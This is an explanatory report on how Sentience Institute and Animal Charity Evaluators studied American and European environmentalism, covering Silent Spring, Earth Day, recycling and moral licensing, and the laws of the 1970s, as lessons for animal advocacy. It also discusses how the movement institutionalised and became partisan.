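# Sentience Institute and the Lessons of the Environmental Movement

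## What Sentience Institute published about environmentalism

Sentience Institute is an American think tank that studies how societies extend moral concern to beings they once disregarded. According to Wikipedia's *Sentience Institute*, Kelly Anthis and Jacy Reese Anthis founded it in June 2017. Both had worked on a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, which gave them $60,000 to cover the first months. The foundation is part of a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good.

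The institute's central idea is the moral circle, the boundary around the beings whose interests a person or society counts for their own sake. Moral circle expansion happens when more beings come inside that boundary, or when those already inside count for more. In its launch post, Sentience Institute looked forward to a society that fully considers every sentient being, regardless of species or "substrate", the material a mind runs on. A sentient being is one that can have good or bad experiences, such as pleasure or suffering. The goal therefore includes any artificial systems that have, or come to have, the capacity for such experiences, which is called artificial sentience. The founders chose to begin with farmed animals.

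Hens cannot campaign for themselves, so any movement on their behalf has to be ally-based, meaning that it is led by people other than its intended beneficiaries. Its leaders never hear from those beneficiaries whether a tactic is working. Sentience Institute notes on its website that experiments can isolate a single variable but rarely measure how behaviour changes over the long run or how people in groups affect one another. Past movements offer evidence on both, though the record is messy.

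### Plans and publications

Sentience Institute's launch post gave British antislavery and environmentalism as examples of movements it might study. The institute published a report on antislavery within six months but did not publish one on environmentalism. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) examined what led the British government to abolish the slave trade in 1807 and later slavery itself.

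By June 2021 the institute had completed five case studies, on British antislavery, the US anti-abortion movement, the anti-death penalty movement (mainly in the US), US prisoners' rights and international Fair Trade. That month Jamie Harris, a researcher at the institute, looked for patterns across them in *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* (2021). Harris called this research incomplete and filled some of the gaps with case studies by outsiders. One, by the charity assessor Animal Charity Evaluators, covered environmentalism in the US and Europe, and another, by a different researcher, covered climate change. Harris credits Animal Charity Evaluators in the footnotes to the discussion of recycling. By then, Animal Charity Evaluators had ended its movement studies, which interns wrote, and had judged their quality to be variable.

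No Sentience Institute report devoted to environmentalism has turned up. The institute has moved on to other subjects. *2024 End of Year Summary* (Anthis, 2024) lists surveys and experiments on "digital minds", digital systems that appear to have faculties such as reasoning and emotion. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) describes more of this work and a continuing survey on animals and food. Neither summary lists a case study of a social movement.

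### The short study of 2019

*How Tractable is Changing the Course of History?* (Harris, 2019), published by the institute, includes a brief account of how American environmentalism developed in the 1960s, alongside accounts of the industrial revolution, the First World War and the French Revolution. Harris examined how far a small group of thoughtful people can steer history. Their influence could be limited by slow trends that nobody controls, by luck, and by decisions that outsiders cannot influence, such as those a politician makes with a single adviser.

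American environmentalism grew substantially in the 1960s. Membership of the Sierra Club, an old American conservation group, doubled in the 1950s, doubled again by 1965 and then tripled by 1970, a twelvefold rise in twenty years. Magazine coverage of environmental issues rose by 300 per cent between the late 1950s and the late 1960s. In a 1990 poll, 63 per cent of Americans supported Earth Day, the annual environmental event, and only 3 per cent opposed it.

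The causes are harder to pin down. Harris took a list of five from the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Angela Mertig:

- an activist culture, especially among the young
- growing knowledge and news coverage of pollution, and of accidents such as the 1969 oil spill at Santa Barbara
- a boom in outdoor recreation, which brought people face to face with the damage
- post-war affluence, which turned attention from material goods to quality of life
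- a decision by older conservation organisations to take on a wider range of issues, with money from foundations

Only the last of these looks like something advocates did on purpose. The other four are trends that helped the movement, and campaigners today can do little except wait for similar ones. Historians also disagree about how much these trends mattered. Ramachandra Guha disputed the role of affluence by pointing to environmental movements among poor people in Malaysia, India, Thailand, Nigeria and Kenya.

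Historians are unusually united in accepting the importance of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. Animal Charity Evaluators had estimated that Carson plausibly brought forward pesticide regulation and the modern American environmental movement by one to ten years. Harris found the top of that range unlikely and preferred an estimate of two years, with 90 per cent confidence that the true figure lay between six months and five years. This is an estimate of counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the book. It is based on Harris's reading of the histories rather than a calculation, so it mostly reflects how much that reading changed one careful reader's view. Two years is still a large effect for one author, though much smaller than founding a movement that would not otherwise have existed.

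### How the institute builds a case study

A full case study is much longer. The one on British antislavery runs to more than 41,000 words, about three-fifths of them history and the rest analysis. *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology* (Harris, 2021) describes how the researcher works mostly from books and articles by historians and social scientists, and uses original documents only to fill gaps. The case study begins with a condensed chronology that makes few causal claims, so if a change in the law and a change in behaviour appear in neighbouring sentences, the reader should not assume that one caused the other. A separate part presents "strategic implications", which are claims about what works that the history appears to support.

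Those claims are weaker than they look. The researchers try to establish that a factor probably played some part in an outcome, but they do not usually try to measure how large a part. They also include implications that they may reject after weighing all the other evidence, because they think leaving them out would be misleading.

The institute's own research shows why a single case deserves little weight. Its anti-abortion study suggested that a movement can gain substantial resources by allying itself closely with the leaders of a well-organised group that shares some of its values. The researchers looked for the same effect in the anti-death penalty movement, which had also courted religious groups, but found that a formal alliance with religious leaders may bring little real support from the leaders or their congregations.

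### How comparable environmentalism is

The institute's main safeguard is to choose its cases for comparability, which is how far two movements share the features that make a lesson from one likely to hold for the other. When comparability is low, a real pattern in the old movement can be useless in the new one. Harris listed nine features that matter, with an example on either side of each, but did not rate environmentalism as a whole. The features are easy enough to apply to it.

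| Feature | Example close to animal and AI advocacy | Example further away | Environmentalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear group of beneficiaries | US civil rights | Anti-globalisation | Often lacking |
| Leaders: beneficiaries or allies | Anti-abortion | US civil rights | Mostly allies, with exceptions |
| Aim of controlling a territory | Gay rights | Irish nationalism | Rare |
| How recent | Anti-death penalty | British antislavery | A mass movement since the 1960s |
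| Power and resources | Fair Trade | Feminism | Considerable |
| Location | Climate movement | Landless Workers' Movement | Global North and South |
| Likeness of beneficiaries to the audience | Wildlife preservation | Feminism | Anything from none to complete |
| Harm as part of daily life | Fair Trade | Anti-death penalty | Yes: driving, heating, shopping |
| New change, status quo or return to an earlier state | Children's rights | Anti-abortion | A mixture |

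Two of Harris's examples of a close match, the climate movement and wildlife preservation, are branches of environmentalism. The movement is recent, and the harm it opposes comes from ordinary habits, as does the harm of animal farming. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Social Movement Analysis* likewise said that environmentalism and animal advocacy share an unusual trait, the need for allies to speak for those without political power.

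How well evidence from environmentalism applies to animal advocacy depends on whom the campaign was meant to benefit. A campaign to save whales asks people to give something up for creatures quite unlike themselves, while a campaign against smog asks them to protect their own lungs. Some of the movement's best-known early victories, the American laws against air and water pollution, are of the second kind. If those laws passed because voters wanted clean air for their own families, they are weak evidence of what a campaign for hens could achieve, since hens can't vote and most voters have no personal stake in their welfare. Guha's cases raise the same difficulty, because several concern communities defending the land and water they live from. Lessons from wildlife protection should therefore apply to animal advocacy better than lessons from pollution control.

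### Extinction Rebellion's borrowed precedents

Harris used an example from environmentalism to illustrate the danger of a poor match. Extinction Rebellion is a direct-action group whose members block roads and accept arrest to force action on climate change. In 2019 its co-founder Roger Hallam claimed that, historically, successful episodes of civil resistance last three to six months. The group's handbook drew its precedents from the suffragettes, the American civil rights movement and the struggle for Indian independence. Harris judged that after three years of intermittent protest with high participation, Extinction Rebellion had arguably achieved one of its three goals.

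Harris's proposed explanation is that the precedents came from suffragettes, black Americans and Indian nationalists, who were demanding rights for themselves, whereas environmentalism is ally-based. Harris did not explain why this distinction should matter so much, but people fighting for their own freedom may bear prison and violence for longer than sympathisers will, and when the police arrest them the public sees the injustice at first hand. Because of the same distinction, Harris left civil rights, gay rights and Indian independence off the institute's list of priorities for study, although other advocates often learn from them.

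The argument is plausible, but one disappointing campaign cannot establish it, and Harris offered it only as a potential explanation. A demand to remake a country's energy supply might well fail within six months no matter who made it. Young climate protesters can also say, with some justification, that they are campaigning for their own future, which makes the distinction between ally and beneficiary less clear. A group can also have an effect without meeting its goals. Under a forum copy of Harris's synthesis, a commenter from the protest group Animal Rebellion reported research suggesting that Extinction Rebellion had shifted public opinion significantly for about £500,000.

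### What the academic literature offered

Research based on secondary sources depends on what historians and sociologists have chosen to ask. In *How is SI Research Different from Existing Social Movement Literature*, Harris (2019) reviewed a range of academic books and activist manuals to see how much advocates could learn from them about which strategies work, and found little of use on environmentalism.

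The historian Hal Rothman, in a 1998 history of the American movement, attributed its rise to post-war prosperity. Harris found only indirect support for this in the book, in broad remarks about what Americans wanted and the observation that the movement declined when the economy stagnated. Robert Gottlieb described how organisers put together the first Earth Day in 1970 and how industry reacted, but gave little attention to measures of its impact and did not try to explain its success. Dunlap and Mertig's edited volume deals mostly with trends and features of the movement. Even its most practical chapter, by the chairman of the Sierra Club, seemed to Harris to be more a retrospective than advice on what to do next. Andrew Jamison and colleagues hoped their study of Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands would be useful to activists, but they discussed tactics only briefly within each country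 and left them out of the comparison between countries.

Harris followed up references from works the institute already knew rather than searching systematically, and claimed only about 70 to 78 per cent confidence in the descriptions of historians and sociologists. A specialist could probably name better books, but the complaint is still fair for the works in question, which were mostly written to explain what environmentalism was.

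Harris found firmer evidence in a smaller field, the study of what protest movements achieve. The sociologist Marco Giugni followed ecology, anti-nuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland over time. Protest had a limited effect on policy by itself and a stronger one when it coincided with political allies, favourable public opinion or both. Harris also reported a later reanalysis that looked for the combinations of conditions under which policy changed. Mobilisation alone was not enough in any of the three countries or on any of the three issues. It was among the necessary conditions for change only in environmental policy. This supports organising, though the evidence comes from three rich democracies and does not separate one tactic from another. In the 2019 review, Harris's first idea for further research was a closer reading of the literature on particular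 movements, with environmentalism as the example.

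## The case study of Silent Spring, Earth Day and recycling

Animal Charity Evaluators' *Environmentalism* (2018), the study Harris borrowed, covers Carson's *Silent Spring*, the first Earth Day and household recycling, and draws six lessons from them. The charity saw two parallels with animal advocacy: both movements need allies, and both have put much of their effort into changing what consumers do, environmentalists through recycling and animal advocates through veganism.

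### Silent Spring

*Silent Spring* (1962) described what six pesticides were doing to wildlife and human health. The best known was DDT, an insecticide that breaks down slowly and builds up in the food chain. The *New Yorker* printed extracts in three parts, the Book of the Month Club chose the book for its roughly 150,000 subscribers, and it stayed on the best-seller list for 31 months. It has sold over two million copies.

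The study relies heavily on Stoll's *Rachel Carson's Silent Spring, a Book that Changed the World* (2012), which describes how the chemical industry fought back. One manufacturer threatened the publisher with a libel suit, and a trade association paid for a publicity campaign. President Kennedy asked his Science Advisory Committee to check Carson's claims, and in May 1963 it reported that they were generally correct. The report did much to quieten her critics. A Dutch scientist who had helped with one chapter said the attacks on him eased after the report appeared.

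Carson was also lucky in her timing. Americans were already anxious about radioactive fallout, a weedkiller had contaminated the cranberry crop in 1959, and in 1962 newspapers reported that the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe.

The United States banned most uses of DDT ten years after *Silent Spring*. Animal Charity Evaluators traced the ban to a congressional hearing at which biologists testified that DDT was thinning the eggshells of birds of prey. The Environmental Protection Agency's official account, *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), describes a different route. The Environmental Defense Fund, a small group of lawyers and scientists, sued the government, and under a court order the agency gave notice in January 1971 that it would cancel all remaining DDT registrations. At the manufacturers' request, the agency held its own hearing, with 125 expert witnesses.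 According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), the hearing examiner recommended withdrawing all the cancellations, but the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, overruled the examiner in June 1972. The case study mentions neither the lawsuit nor Ruckelshaus's decision, though the ban owed a good deal to both.

### The comparison across countries

Readers in many European countries had the same book, but their governments acted at very different times. Animal Charity Evaluators thought this resembled a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher expose similar groups to different conditions.

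| Country | Action on pesticides | Circumstances the charity emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Banned DDT in 1969 | Well-known naturalists were already warning about poisoned birds and mercury in lakes |
| United States | Ended most uses of DDT in 1972 | Recent health scares, and heavy spraying in plain view |
| Netherlands | Acted in the 1960s | Birds of prey were dying |
| West Germany | Began a federal environmental programme in 1971, but the movement peaked in the 1980s | Voters associated criticism of modern industry with the discredited right |
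| Britain | Restricted many pesticides in 1985 | Officials could point to weak rules dating from 1952 and 1960 |
| France | Revised its system in 1972 but did not ban DDT until the 2000s | A registration system already existed, and a leading toxicologist vouched for it |

The comparison cannot show how much the book achieved, because all of these countries had it. At best it could show which conditions allow such a book to matter, and six countries are too few for that when they differ in so many ways. Stoll adds that European farms had smaller fields and more varied crops and were rarely sprayed from planes, and that Europeans had more faith in their governments and scientists. They were also still enjoying their recovery from the war and were reluctant to criticise it. In Denmark, Italy and Spain the book made little impression because people thought pesticides were an American problem.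 With so many possible causes, one could have explained almost any pattern of dates.

The charity emphasised the idea that weak existing rules had delayed action in Britain and France, whereas American pesticide use was "unregulated". But the United States had regulated pesticides since 1910. Stoll writes that the American laws were mainly meant to ensure that products worked and were not fraudulent, and the French registration system had much the same purpose. The United States and France responded differently despite having similarly weak rules, so the rules alone cannot explain the difference.

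Animal advocates disagree about whether better conditions on farms hasten or delay the end of animal farming. Sentience Institute suggested that if American regulation had "leapfrogged" that of Britain and France, the episode could count as evidence that small reforms stall larger ones. The EPA's chronology shows little sign of such a leap, because the 1972 order completed a long series of partial restrictions. The Forest Service stopped spraying DDT near water on its land in 1957. The Department of Agriculture cancelled its use on one group of crops after another between 1967 and 1970, and by the early 1970s cotton accounted for more than 80 per cent of the remaining use.

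The case study still supports one negative conclusion, that publicity and eminent supporters are not enough to bring quick action. The head of France's Academy of Sciences introduced the French translation of *Silent Spring*, and the House of Lords debated the book at length, yet neither France nor Britain acted quickly.

### What would have happened without Carson

Animal Charity Evaluators first considered whether somebody else would have written *Silent Spring* if Carson had not. The popular environmental books of the previous fifteen years had dealt with natural history, conservation or overpopulation, and Carson had tried and failed to interest other writers in pesticides. Unknown to her, Murray Bookchin had written *Our Synthetic Environment*, which also warned about DDT. It came out five days before the *New Yorker* began publishing extracts from *Silent Spring*, but Carson's book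 soon eclipsed it. The charity doubted that Bookchin would have done as well even without competition from Carson, because he was a self-described anarchist who blamed the economic system, while she was a political moderate who had already written three best-sellers. It concluded that no other author would have taken her place for at least a few years.

Sentience Institute thought it fairly probable that American pesticide regulation would have come at around the same time without Carson. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, researchers linked DDT to thin eggshells and to the collapse of peregrine falcon and brown pelican populations. Die-offs among birds of prey had pushed Britain and the Netherlands to tighten their rules, and they could have done the same in the United States. Carson may have made Americans more receptive to this research, or even sped it up, though a history of the falcon's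 decline by the scientist David Peakall does not mention her. The charity found it much harder to believe that falcon deaths could have started a mass movement.

The possible estimates of Carson's influence range from no difference at all to her being the main cause of the American movement, its laws and eventually the worldwide ban on DDT in farming. Sentience Institute estimated that she sped up both regulation and the movement by one to ten years. It doesn't derive those numbers from its argument, and for regulation they fit its argument poorly, because if the rules would probably have arrived at about the same time anyway, the best estimate should be close to zero. American use of DDT had also peaked in 1959, three years before Silent Spring appeared. The EPA attributes the decline partly to public concern and government restrictions, but also to insects' growing resistance and to better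 alternatives. The estimate is easier to defend for the movement, where Carson had no obvious substitute.

### Earth Day

Even so, there was not much of a movement for some years after *Silent Spring*. Macmillan's *The Prehistory of Earth Day*, an extract from a history by Adam Rome, describes scattered efforts in the 1960s. The old conservation groups worked on wildlife and wilderness, while separate local groups fought smog. Commentators only began to speak of "the environmental movement" in the run-up to the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970.

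Gaylord Nelson, a senator from Wisconsin, founded Earth Day after trying to work through the president and Congress. In 1963 he persuaded President Kennedy to tour 11 states to promote conservation, but reporters kept asking about the nuclear test-ban treaty. No member of Congress signed on to his proposal to ban DDT. After the Santa Barbara oil spill of 1969, he decided to copy the coordinated local protests of the anti-Vietnam War movement.

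Animal Charity Evaluators admired how Nelson's team combined central and local work. A small office in Washington supplied teaching materials, model speeches and publicity, and left each community to choose its own events and issues. Holding all the events on one day made them national news. The organisers picked a date between the spring holiday and final exams, and about 2,000 colleges and 10,000 schools took part. The organisers estimated total turnout at 20 million, a tenth of the population. Congress went into recess so that members could speak at events back home.

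The coalition was deliberately broad. Nelson's co-chair was a Republican congressman, and the national coordinator, Denis Hayes, hired young activists from the anti-war and civil rights movements. These activists brought experience and gave the organisers a partial answer to the complaint that Earth Day was a distraction from more urgent causes. The subject matter widened too, and Nelson's speech that day included rats in the ghetto and hungry children.

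The case study cites two polls as signs of success. In one, the share of Americans who called protecting the environment an important goal rose from 1 per cent in 1969 to 25 per cent in May 1971. In the other, the share who put clean air and water among their top three political priorities rose from 17 per cent in 1965 to 53 per cent in 1970. The first poll's period includes the months after the Santa Barbara oil spill and a fire on Cleveland's polluted Cuyahoga River, and most of the second's came before Earth Day. Nelson wrote that the day "organized itself". The charity accepted that Congress would probably have passed similar environmental laws anyway, and credited Earth Day with speeding them up and perhaps extending their reach. It gave Earth Day slightly too little credit because it believed the Environmental Protection Agency had existed since 1 January 1970. The National Environmental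 Policy Act was signed on that date, but the agency did not open until December.

*Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023) has since provided better evidence by comparing communities that had unusually bad weather on 22 April 1970 with communities that did not. Rain on one day has little to do with a town's politics, so this is much closer to a natural experiment than a comparison of Sweden with France. Ten to twenty years later, support for the environment was weaker in the places that had bad weather, especially among people who had been of school age in 1970. The paper also links bad weather that day to more carbon monoxide in the air and a greater risk of congenital abnormalities in babies born over the following decades. The method compares one place with another, so it cannot measure Earth Day's effect on the country as a whole, including its effect on Congress. The results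 do suggest that a single day of well-organised local events can have effects that last for decades.

### Recycling

Recycling is a rare large movement that focused on household habits. Americans recycled 9.3 per cent of their municipal waste in 1975 and 34.3 per cent in 2013. In a 2014 survey, 76 per cent said they recycled all or most of the time and 96 per cent at least occasionally, mostly without being legally required to. Animal Charity Evaluators reported that the carbon saved by recycling in 2013 was equivalent to taking 39 million cars off the road for a year, about 15 per cent of the nation's vehicles.

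The benefits of recycling are clearer than its costs. The charity did not work out what recycling cost, or whether campaigners would have achieved more by asking for something else, and it left open whether the strategy was cost-effective. It also warned against expecting the same success with food. People have little attachment to landfills, whereas American meat, egg and dairy producers pay into federal programmes that promote their products. When researchers asked Americans why it was acceptable to eat meat, 83 to 91 per cent of the reasons they gave were that it is natural, normal, necessary or nice.

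### Moral licensing

Some environmentalists suspected that recycling also did harm by encouraging moral licensing, the tendency to feel free to do less good after a small good act. People who sort their rubbish might feel that they have done their share. The fundraiser Roger Craver said that sorting trash had "done more to hurt the environmental movement than anything I can think of".

The charity cited experiments by Jesse Catlin and Yitong Wang to support this worry. They asked 44 undergraduates to test scissors by cutting shapes out of paper, and gave half of them a recycling bin as well as a trash can. According to the case study, the students with the recycling bin used almost three times as much paper. Pacific Standard's *Recycling* quotes the researchers as finding "almost twice", and Waste360 (2012) puts the increase at 82 per cent. Catlin and Wang also weighed the paper towels used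 in a university men's room for 15 days before they installed a recycling bin and 15 days after. Use rose by 16 or 17 per cent, roughly half a towel per person.

As Waste360 pointed out, the paper and towels were free, so the result may not carry over to things that people have to buy. It is also doubtful that this is moral licensing, because nobody had done a good deed before wasting the paper. Van Doorn and Kurz (2021) draw the same distinction in *The warm glow of recycling can make us more wasteful*. They gave 302 people biscuits to taste and let them either throw the leftovers away or carry them upstairs for others to eat. Of those with leftovers, 39.2 per cent threw them out when the bin was for general waste and 42.0 per cent when it was for organic waste, but 74.5 per cent did so when they believed the waste would become fuel for local buses. A recycling scheme can make waste feel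 like a contribution, which is a good reason to design such schemes carefully, but it does not imply that people who do one small good thing lose interest in doing more.

The charity supported that broader claim with Mazar and Zhong's *Do green products make us better people?* (2010), which found that people behaved less altruistically, and were more likely to cheat and steal, after buying environmentally friendly products than after buying ordinary ones. The charity concluded that licensing probably outweighs moral consistency, the opposite tendency for one good act to lead to another.

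The evidence for moral licensing has weakened since. Urban, Bahník and Braun Kohlová (2019), in *Green consumption does not make people cheat*, ran three experiments on the same question with 1,274 participants and found no licensing. In *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* (2021), the same researchers repeated a study of whether one green act discourages another, and again found no effect. The charity had taken its definition of licensing from a 2009 paper by Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues, and *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* had already reported three failures to reproduce that paper's result, the last with 940 participants.

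Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, tested the field as a whole by replicating randomly selected studies online, with samples two and a half times the original size. Among the 25 findings in their main analysis, 73 per cent of the originals had shown licensing. Only 8 per cent of the replications did, while 72 per cent showed no effect and 20 per cent showed consistency, including two on environmental behaviour.

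Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, narrow the conditions under which moral licensing seems to occur. They measure effects in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) put the average effect at 0.31 but found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that null results were going unpublished. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) covers 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when other people were watching and practically zero when nobody was. If that is right, online replications would tend to miss the effect because it depends on having an audience.

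The most useful evidence for campaigners comes from *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 217 effects. Licensing was reliable only in experiments that measured bad behaviour, such as cheating, with an effect size of 0.25. In experiments that followed a small request for help with a larger one, people who had received the small request were more likely to agree to the larger one, with an effect size of 0.44. These experiments are the closest laboratory counterpart to asking someone to give up meat for a day and later asking for more. They measure agreement over a short period and cannot establish how a diet changes over years, but their result points against the charity's warning.

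### The six lessons

Animal Charity Evaluators asked animal advocates to give more weight to six claims, and said that they should weigh these against other evidence.

- Moral licensing is a significant concern, so advocates should be sceptical of encouraging small actions. This had the most experimental support when the charity published it and is now the weakest of the six.
- Scientific credibility makes the public and political leaders more receptive. Carson's vindication by Kennedy's committee is a good example, and the lesson is among the better supported. In France, though, a toxicologist's reputation helped to protect the existing system.
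- Books and large public events can have a great effect if the timing and credibility are right. The weather study now supports this for events. For books the evidence is one famous success, which cannot tell a prospective author the odds.
- A sense of urgency is key to discussion and change. Disasters did precede action in several countries, but campaigners rarely control when a disaster happens, and the argument that existing rules sapped urgency in Britain and France is shaky.
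- Broad coalitions increase participation and show that support is diverse. Earth Day fits this well, though nobody can compare it with a narrower version of the same event.
- Moderate, mainstream strategies can succeed despite criticism from radicals. Earth Day is enough to show that this can happen, which is all the lesson claims.

### Why the charity ended the project

Animal Charity Evaluators planned to publish a case study about every other month in 2015 and then look for common patterns among them. It never carried out the second stage, and it closed the project while setting its research priorities for 2018. The archived pages now carry a notice that the work no longer represents the quality of the organization's most current research.

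Animal Charity Evaluators' reasons concerned how it produced the studies. Interns usually worked on them part-time for three months, which some said was too short. They then left, so there was little opportunity to revise the studies or build expertise. Most of the studies also predate the charity's process for reviewing research. The charity thought it should have chosen narrower subjects, made better use of the academic literature and consulted more experts. A specialist reviewer would probably have caught the mistakes about the scissors experiment, the DDT hearing and the founding date of the Environmental Protection Agency.

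The charity did not retract any particular findings, and it still believed that learning from other movements might be vital to animal advocacy. But doing this properly might have meant hiring an expert in social movements, and the charity decided it could not spare the resources.

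## Environmental laws, permanent organisations and the radical and moderate flanks

The United States enacted the core of its environmental law in four years. President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act on January 1, 1970, and three other major laws followed by the end of 1973.

| Law | What it did | Votes in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| National Environmental Policy Act, January 1970 | Made federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead | House 372–15, Senate by voice vote |
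| Clean Air Act, December 1970 | Set national standards for air quality and strict limits for new cars | Senate 73–0, House 374–1 |
| Clean Water Act, October 1972 | Banned factories and sewage works from discharging waste into rivers and lakes without a permit | Senate 52–12, House 247–23 |
| Endangered Species Act, December 1973 | Banned the killing or harming of animals on a list of threatened species | Senate 92–0, House 390–12 |

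The votes are those by which each chamber first passed its bill, except for the Clean Water Act, where they are the votes that overrode Nixon's veto. The four laws belong to a longer series that also includes a major pesticide law from 1972, listed in *The institutionalization of environmental movements* (Schreurs, 2009). Support for clean air was still broad two decades later. In 1990 the Senate passed amendments to the Clean Air Act by 89 votes to 10 and the House by 401 to 25, according to *Climate action needs bipartisan spirit*, from the Maine conservation group NRCM.

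When Animal Charity Evaluators estimated Carson's influence, it placed the air, water and species laws in the 1960s, although it dated the last two correctly elsewhere in the same study. The laws actually passed eight to eleven years after *Silent Spring*, which leaves more time for other causes to have contributed.

Congress did pass weaker laws in the 1960s. In 1965, the House approved a bill on vehicle pollution by 294 votes to 4, according to the University of Delaware Library. The engine maker Caterpillar opposed writing specific emission limits into the law, and the Johnson administration preferred a version that gave officials more flexibility over standards and timing. In a law review history of the Clean Air Act, Daniels and colleagues found nothing in federal law before 1970 that would count as meaningful pollution control by modern standards.

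The 1970 act removed much of that flexibility. It required national air quality standards and gave the states four to six years to enforce them. Officials could inspect private property and make factories install pollution monitors, and violators faced fines and jail. The Senate's bill was supposed to cut pollution from cars by 90 per cent within five years, according to *This Day in History*, an environmental history calendar.

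The EPA later used computer models to estimate that, without the programmes developed under the act, an additional 205,000 people would have died prematurely by 1990. Some states would probably have cleaned up their air without a federal law, so the figure is a better estimate of the value of clean air than of the act's own effect. In *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020* (2011), the agency projected that the 1990 amendments would prevent more than 230,000 early deaths in 2020 and that their benefits would exceed their costs by more than thirty to one.

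### Who was responsible for the laws

Salon's *Nixon's environmental bandwagon* (2016) describes how Nixon expected to face Edmund Muskie in the 1972 election. Muskie, a Democratic senator from Maine nicknamed "Mr. Clean", chaired the subcommittee on air and water pollution. In January 1970 Nixon promised the most comprehensive and costly pollution programme in American history. Muskie then added tough requirements for carmakers to the clean air bill. According to Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty* (2020), Nixon considered a veto, but aides persuaded him to sign the bill and seek changes later. Democrats also controlled both chambers of Congress, so Nixon could not easily stop strict bills from reaching him.

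The two men were competing for voters who could see and smell the pollution. Time (1970) attributed the Senate vote to "public anger against dirty air". One senator congratulated the bill's sponsors on having "gotten motherhood through", meaning that hardly anyone could oppose it. Even Robert Griffin of Michigan, a firm supporter of the car industry, made only a nominal protest before voting for it.

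Campaigners deserve some of the credit for that anger. Earth Day fell between Nixon's promise and the Senate vote, and it gave politicians a good idea of how many people cared. But Congress had been working on air pollution before anyone spoke of an environmental movement, and much of the law's strictness came from the competition between Nixon and Muskie. This fits Giugni's finding that protest affects policy mainly when protesters also have political allies and favourable public opinion.

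Voters wanted clean air for themselves, so animal advocates can't count on a similar contest over hens. The Endangered Species Act is a more encouraging precedent, because nearly every member of Congress voted to protect animals that gave most voters no direct benefit. But the act protects species, and farmed chickens are in no danger of extinction. A law that ended intensive farming would also affect food prices for almost everyone.

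### What permanence secured and what it cost

Institutionalisation occurs when a movement's aims and people become part of permanent organisations, agencies and law. Coglianese (2001), in *Social Movements, Law, and Society*, traced how this happened to American environmentalism. In the early 1970s campaigners pursued what he calls "transformational" law reform, which made sweeping changes to the law. From the late 1970s they turned to "normal" law reform, seeking smaller changes and defending what they had already won.

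Environmental organisations now had statutes and a federal agency to defend. Congress had also given citizens and environmental groups the right to sue to enforce the rules. The Environmental Defense Fund had already used the courts to make the government act on DDT, and the new rights made litigation a regular part of the movement's work. Environmental organisations also grew in size and number.

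Coglianese argues that law and public opinion support each other. The law maintains environmental protection when public attention is elsewhere, and broad but mostly dormant public sympathy makes the law hard to repeal, because campaigners can rouse that sympathy when somebody tries. He therefore warns reformers that changing the law is not enough, since a law may not last without public acceptance. The warning also applies to animal advocacy, because a sudden legislative victory for farmed animals would have to survive the next few elections.

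The movement's early success also made further progress harder. Once the worst smog and sewage had gone, people felt less urgency about problems they could not see, such as global warming. New laws on the scale of those passed in the 1970s would need a crisis to prompt them, but the existing laws make such crises less likely. Coglianese expected no comparable burst of legislation for many decades.

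Critics add that permanent organisations stopped mobilising the public. Loewentheil compared the campaigns for climate legislation and health care reform in the Congress of 2009–10. Health care campaigners concentrated on building public support, while the climate movement tried mainly to win allies in Washington. President Obama gave priority to health care, apparently because he thought the public wanted it more. His health care law passed and the climate bill failed. The two bills differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that a public campaign would have saved the climate bill. It does show the risk of relying on insiders.

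The 2004 essay *The Death of Environmentalism* accused the large environmental organisations of offering technical policies instead of a vision that could win wide support. The legal scholar Christopher Stone agreed in *Is Environmentalism Dead?* that there was plenty to be frustrated about, including slow progress on carbon emissions and continued overfishing.

Critics also questioned whom the organisations served. In 1990 the SouthWest Organizing Project, a community group in New Mexico, and its allies wrote to the largest national environmental groups, objecting that few people of colour were on the groups' staff and boards, although pollution often hit communities of colour hardest. Farmed animals cannot make such complaints to the organisations that advocate for them.

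### When environmentalism became partisan

Near-unanimous votes like those of the 1970s would be hard to imagine today. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, examined why. *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* uses opinion polls to show that the gap between Republicans and Democrats on the environment is unusually wide compared with the gap on other issues, in other countries and in the United States at other times. His best international evidence is a 2021 Pew Research Center survey of 17 advanced economies.

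Heninger (2024), in *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*, found no sign that partisan conflict helped the movement, even though political fights attract press coverage that could bring an issue to people who had never thought about it. As partisanship rose, overall public support stayed flat or fell and Congress passed fewer major laws. Presidents relied more on executive action, which their successors could reverse. The Senate unanimously ratified four international environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but refused to ratify four that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001, including the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

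*A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes Heninger's full report as interesting but critically flawed. The reviewer would have recommended that an academic conference reject it.

The claim that partisanship caused the legislative failure is open to question. On Coglianese's account, lawmaking would have slowed similarly even if the parties had not changed, because Congress had already dealt with the most visible problems. Climate policy also requires more of the public than a limit on factory smoke does, and industries had learned to organise against regulation. Any of these factors could have both reduced the number of new laws and driven the parties apart.

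The claim about unstable policy is easier to accept. The largest American climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, passed without any Republican votes, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of its tax credits. Its passage is evidence that a partisan cause can win major legislation, but a law that only one party supports is at risk whenever the other takes power. A young movement has good reason to recruit sponsors from both parties early, as Gaylord Nelson did for Earth Day, because this is much harder once voters associate the issue with one side.

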